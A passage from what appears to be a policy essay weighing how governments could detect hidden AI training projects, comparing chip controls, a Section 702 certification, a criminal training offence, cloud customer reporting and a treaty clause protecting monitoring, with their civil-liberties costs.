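New chips are much easier to control because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC does most of the advanced packaging for AI chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. In the worst case, governments could halt production. If no new chips escaped control, agencies would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Tracking chips also intrudes less on people than reading their email.

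But controlling the supply does nothing about chips that people already own, including the gaming GPUs that Byrnes worries about. And if the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to one H100 after about two and a half years to give the same protection. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they say it would be wrong to try.

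Chip controls may still catch a small team that has invented a new technique. Under the draft treaty, inspectors in declared facilities would check that large training runs use only approved methods. If a team tested its technique on eight hidden chips and then tried it on a big cluster, inspectors would catch it there without any agency having to read the team's messages. This would work if Barnett is right that small teams mostly supply ideas to larger projects, but not if Byrnes is right that one GPU is enough, because the team would never need the big cluster.

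Supporters of surveillance reply that partial detection can still deter. An agency that found one hidden project in five each year would find about half of them within three years. Groups, unlike people working alone, also face the risk that a member will talk. If each of ten members had a 5% chance of going to the authorities in a given year, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one did. Scher guesses that a credible criminal ban would cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

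Deterrence works only if discovery has consequences. Project D's work is legal, so at present its owner would face embarrassment but no legal penalty if it were discovered. The deterrence argument therefore supports a ban first and surveillance second. It is also weaker for projects that a government runs in secret, because that government would not punish its own staff.

### Four possible reforms

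The table compares four changes that governments could make, separately or together.

| Reform | Project A, 64 rented GPUs | Project B, 500 chips in China | Project C, volunteers | Project D, eight GPUs offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 certification on AI | opens its messages and files even if it is a private company | adds little, since B uses no American provider | covers foreign members who use American services | adds nothing |
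| Criminal offence | allows a warrant for its files at the American provider | has no practical effect | allows warrants against American members | allows a warrant if there is evidence that she broke the limit |
| Customer reporting | reveals it without a tip | adds nothing | reveals only members who rent enough GPUs | adds nothing |
| Treaty clause protecting monitoring | limits how far its home government can obstruct a search | limits how far China can obstruct a search | protects monitoring of members in treaty countries | gives similar protection to Chinese monitoring of her |

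**A Section 702 certification on AI.** If Congress restored Section 702, the government could submit a certification on AI, as it did for drugs. Lawfare's *Summary* of the 2020 submission lists what came with each certification, including statements from the heads of four agencies and each agency's own rules for storing and searching the data. The court could therefore approve limits that apply only to the AI certification, such as barring the FBI from searching this material for information about Americans.

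The new powers would expose engineers and academics abroad to surveillance, along with the Americans who write to them. Ten thousand new targets would add only 3% to the current number of targets, but if each corresponded with 20 Americans, up to 200,000 Americans could have messages in the database. A narrow definition would limit this exposure, for example by covering secret attempts to train a model above a stated size instead of "artificial intelligence" in general.

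The renewal bill that the House passed in April would also have the intelligence director's office do a monthly review of every FBI search about an American, and would make knowing violations a crime, according to Banner and Backbone. The review would miss any search that a filter failed to log. An expiry date would force Congress to look at the results, and the government should publish how many AI targets it had and how many turned out to be hidden projects. Those counts would be more useful to lawmakers than a description like "monumental", which officials have used for the effect of their collection on drugs.

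**A criminal offence.** Congress could make it a crime to train a model without approval using more than 10²² operations, the level at which the draft treaty starts monitoring. Of the four reforms, only this one would let American investigators search Project D. Project D's eight chips are below the treaty's limit of 16, but at full speed they would reach 10²² operations in about two weeks. If its developer's electricity bill showed that the server had run all month, and a former colleague said she was training a large model, a judge might find probable cause.

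Someone who was only running a finished model could have the same bill. Ordinary purchases and bills could become evidence against students, start-ups and hobbyists near the limit. A ban on research would reach further. The draft treaty would forbid teaching or publishing prohibited research, which would raise a First Amendment problem in the United States. The closest precedent is a law that makes information about designing nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it. The government tried to enforce that law against a magazine, *The Progressive*, in 1979, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

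Of the four reforms, the AI offence has the strongest safeguard, because searches under it would need a warrant. An investigator has to swear to the evidence before a judge, and the target usually learns of the search. The federal courts publish a yearly count of criminal wiretaps and of the arrests and convictions that follow, and could do the same for these searches. The offence should also expire unless Congress renews it. As training becomes more efficient, models that stay under a fixed limit will become more capable each year, and lawmakers will come under pressure to lower the limit.

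**Customer reporting.** Two of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would make computing providers check who their customers are, and five would require reports on computing use. Congress could require American providers to report anyone who rents more than 16 H100-equivalents. Renting 16 costs about $23,000 a month at $2 an hour for each chip. The reports would include Project A from its first month, along with many universities and start-ups. Customers could avoid being reported by renting from a foreign provider.

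A judge cannot sensibly approve each report, because the reports require no suspicion. A better rule would send them to a regulator and require an intelligence agency to get a court order for a named customer's file. The regulator should also delete old reports and publish how many were false leads, a count missing for Sacramento's electricity tips. The Surveillance Accountability Act, in a House committee since April, would instead require probable cause before federal law enforcement could obtain Americans' private digital data, and that might cover these reports.

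The draft treaty's promise not to interfere with monitoring comes from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. At that time the protected methods were mainly satellites and radars, which watch a country from outside. Extending the promise to cyber operations would be a much bigger concession. The draft protects only monitoring that is consistent with international law, and governments disagree about whether international law allows breaking into another country's computers. Washington could call its intrusion into B's network protected monitoring while Beijing called it an attack.

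The rule against deliberate concealment raises a similar problem. In the SALT II agreement of 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to encrypt signals from missile tests when doing so would impede verification. A company that encrypts its AI work also makes verification harder, but its purpose is usually to prevent theft. The negotiators would have to decide whether Project B could use confidential computing.

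The clause would apply to both countries, so it would newly expose American companies and researchers to Chinese spying. The FBI might have to tolerate a Chinese intrusion into an AI company's network, or even into Project D's email. Court approval would be hard to arrange, because neither country would let the other's judges supervise its spies. The negotiators could instead protect only methods that stay outside private networks, give the clause an expiry date, and publish the number and results of inspections. Those limits would make the clause much easier for China to accept, but it would no longer protect the break-ins that might reveal what B was doing.
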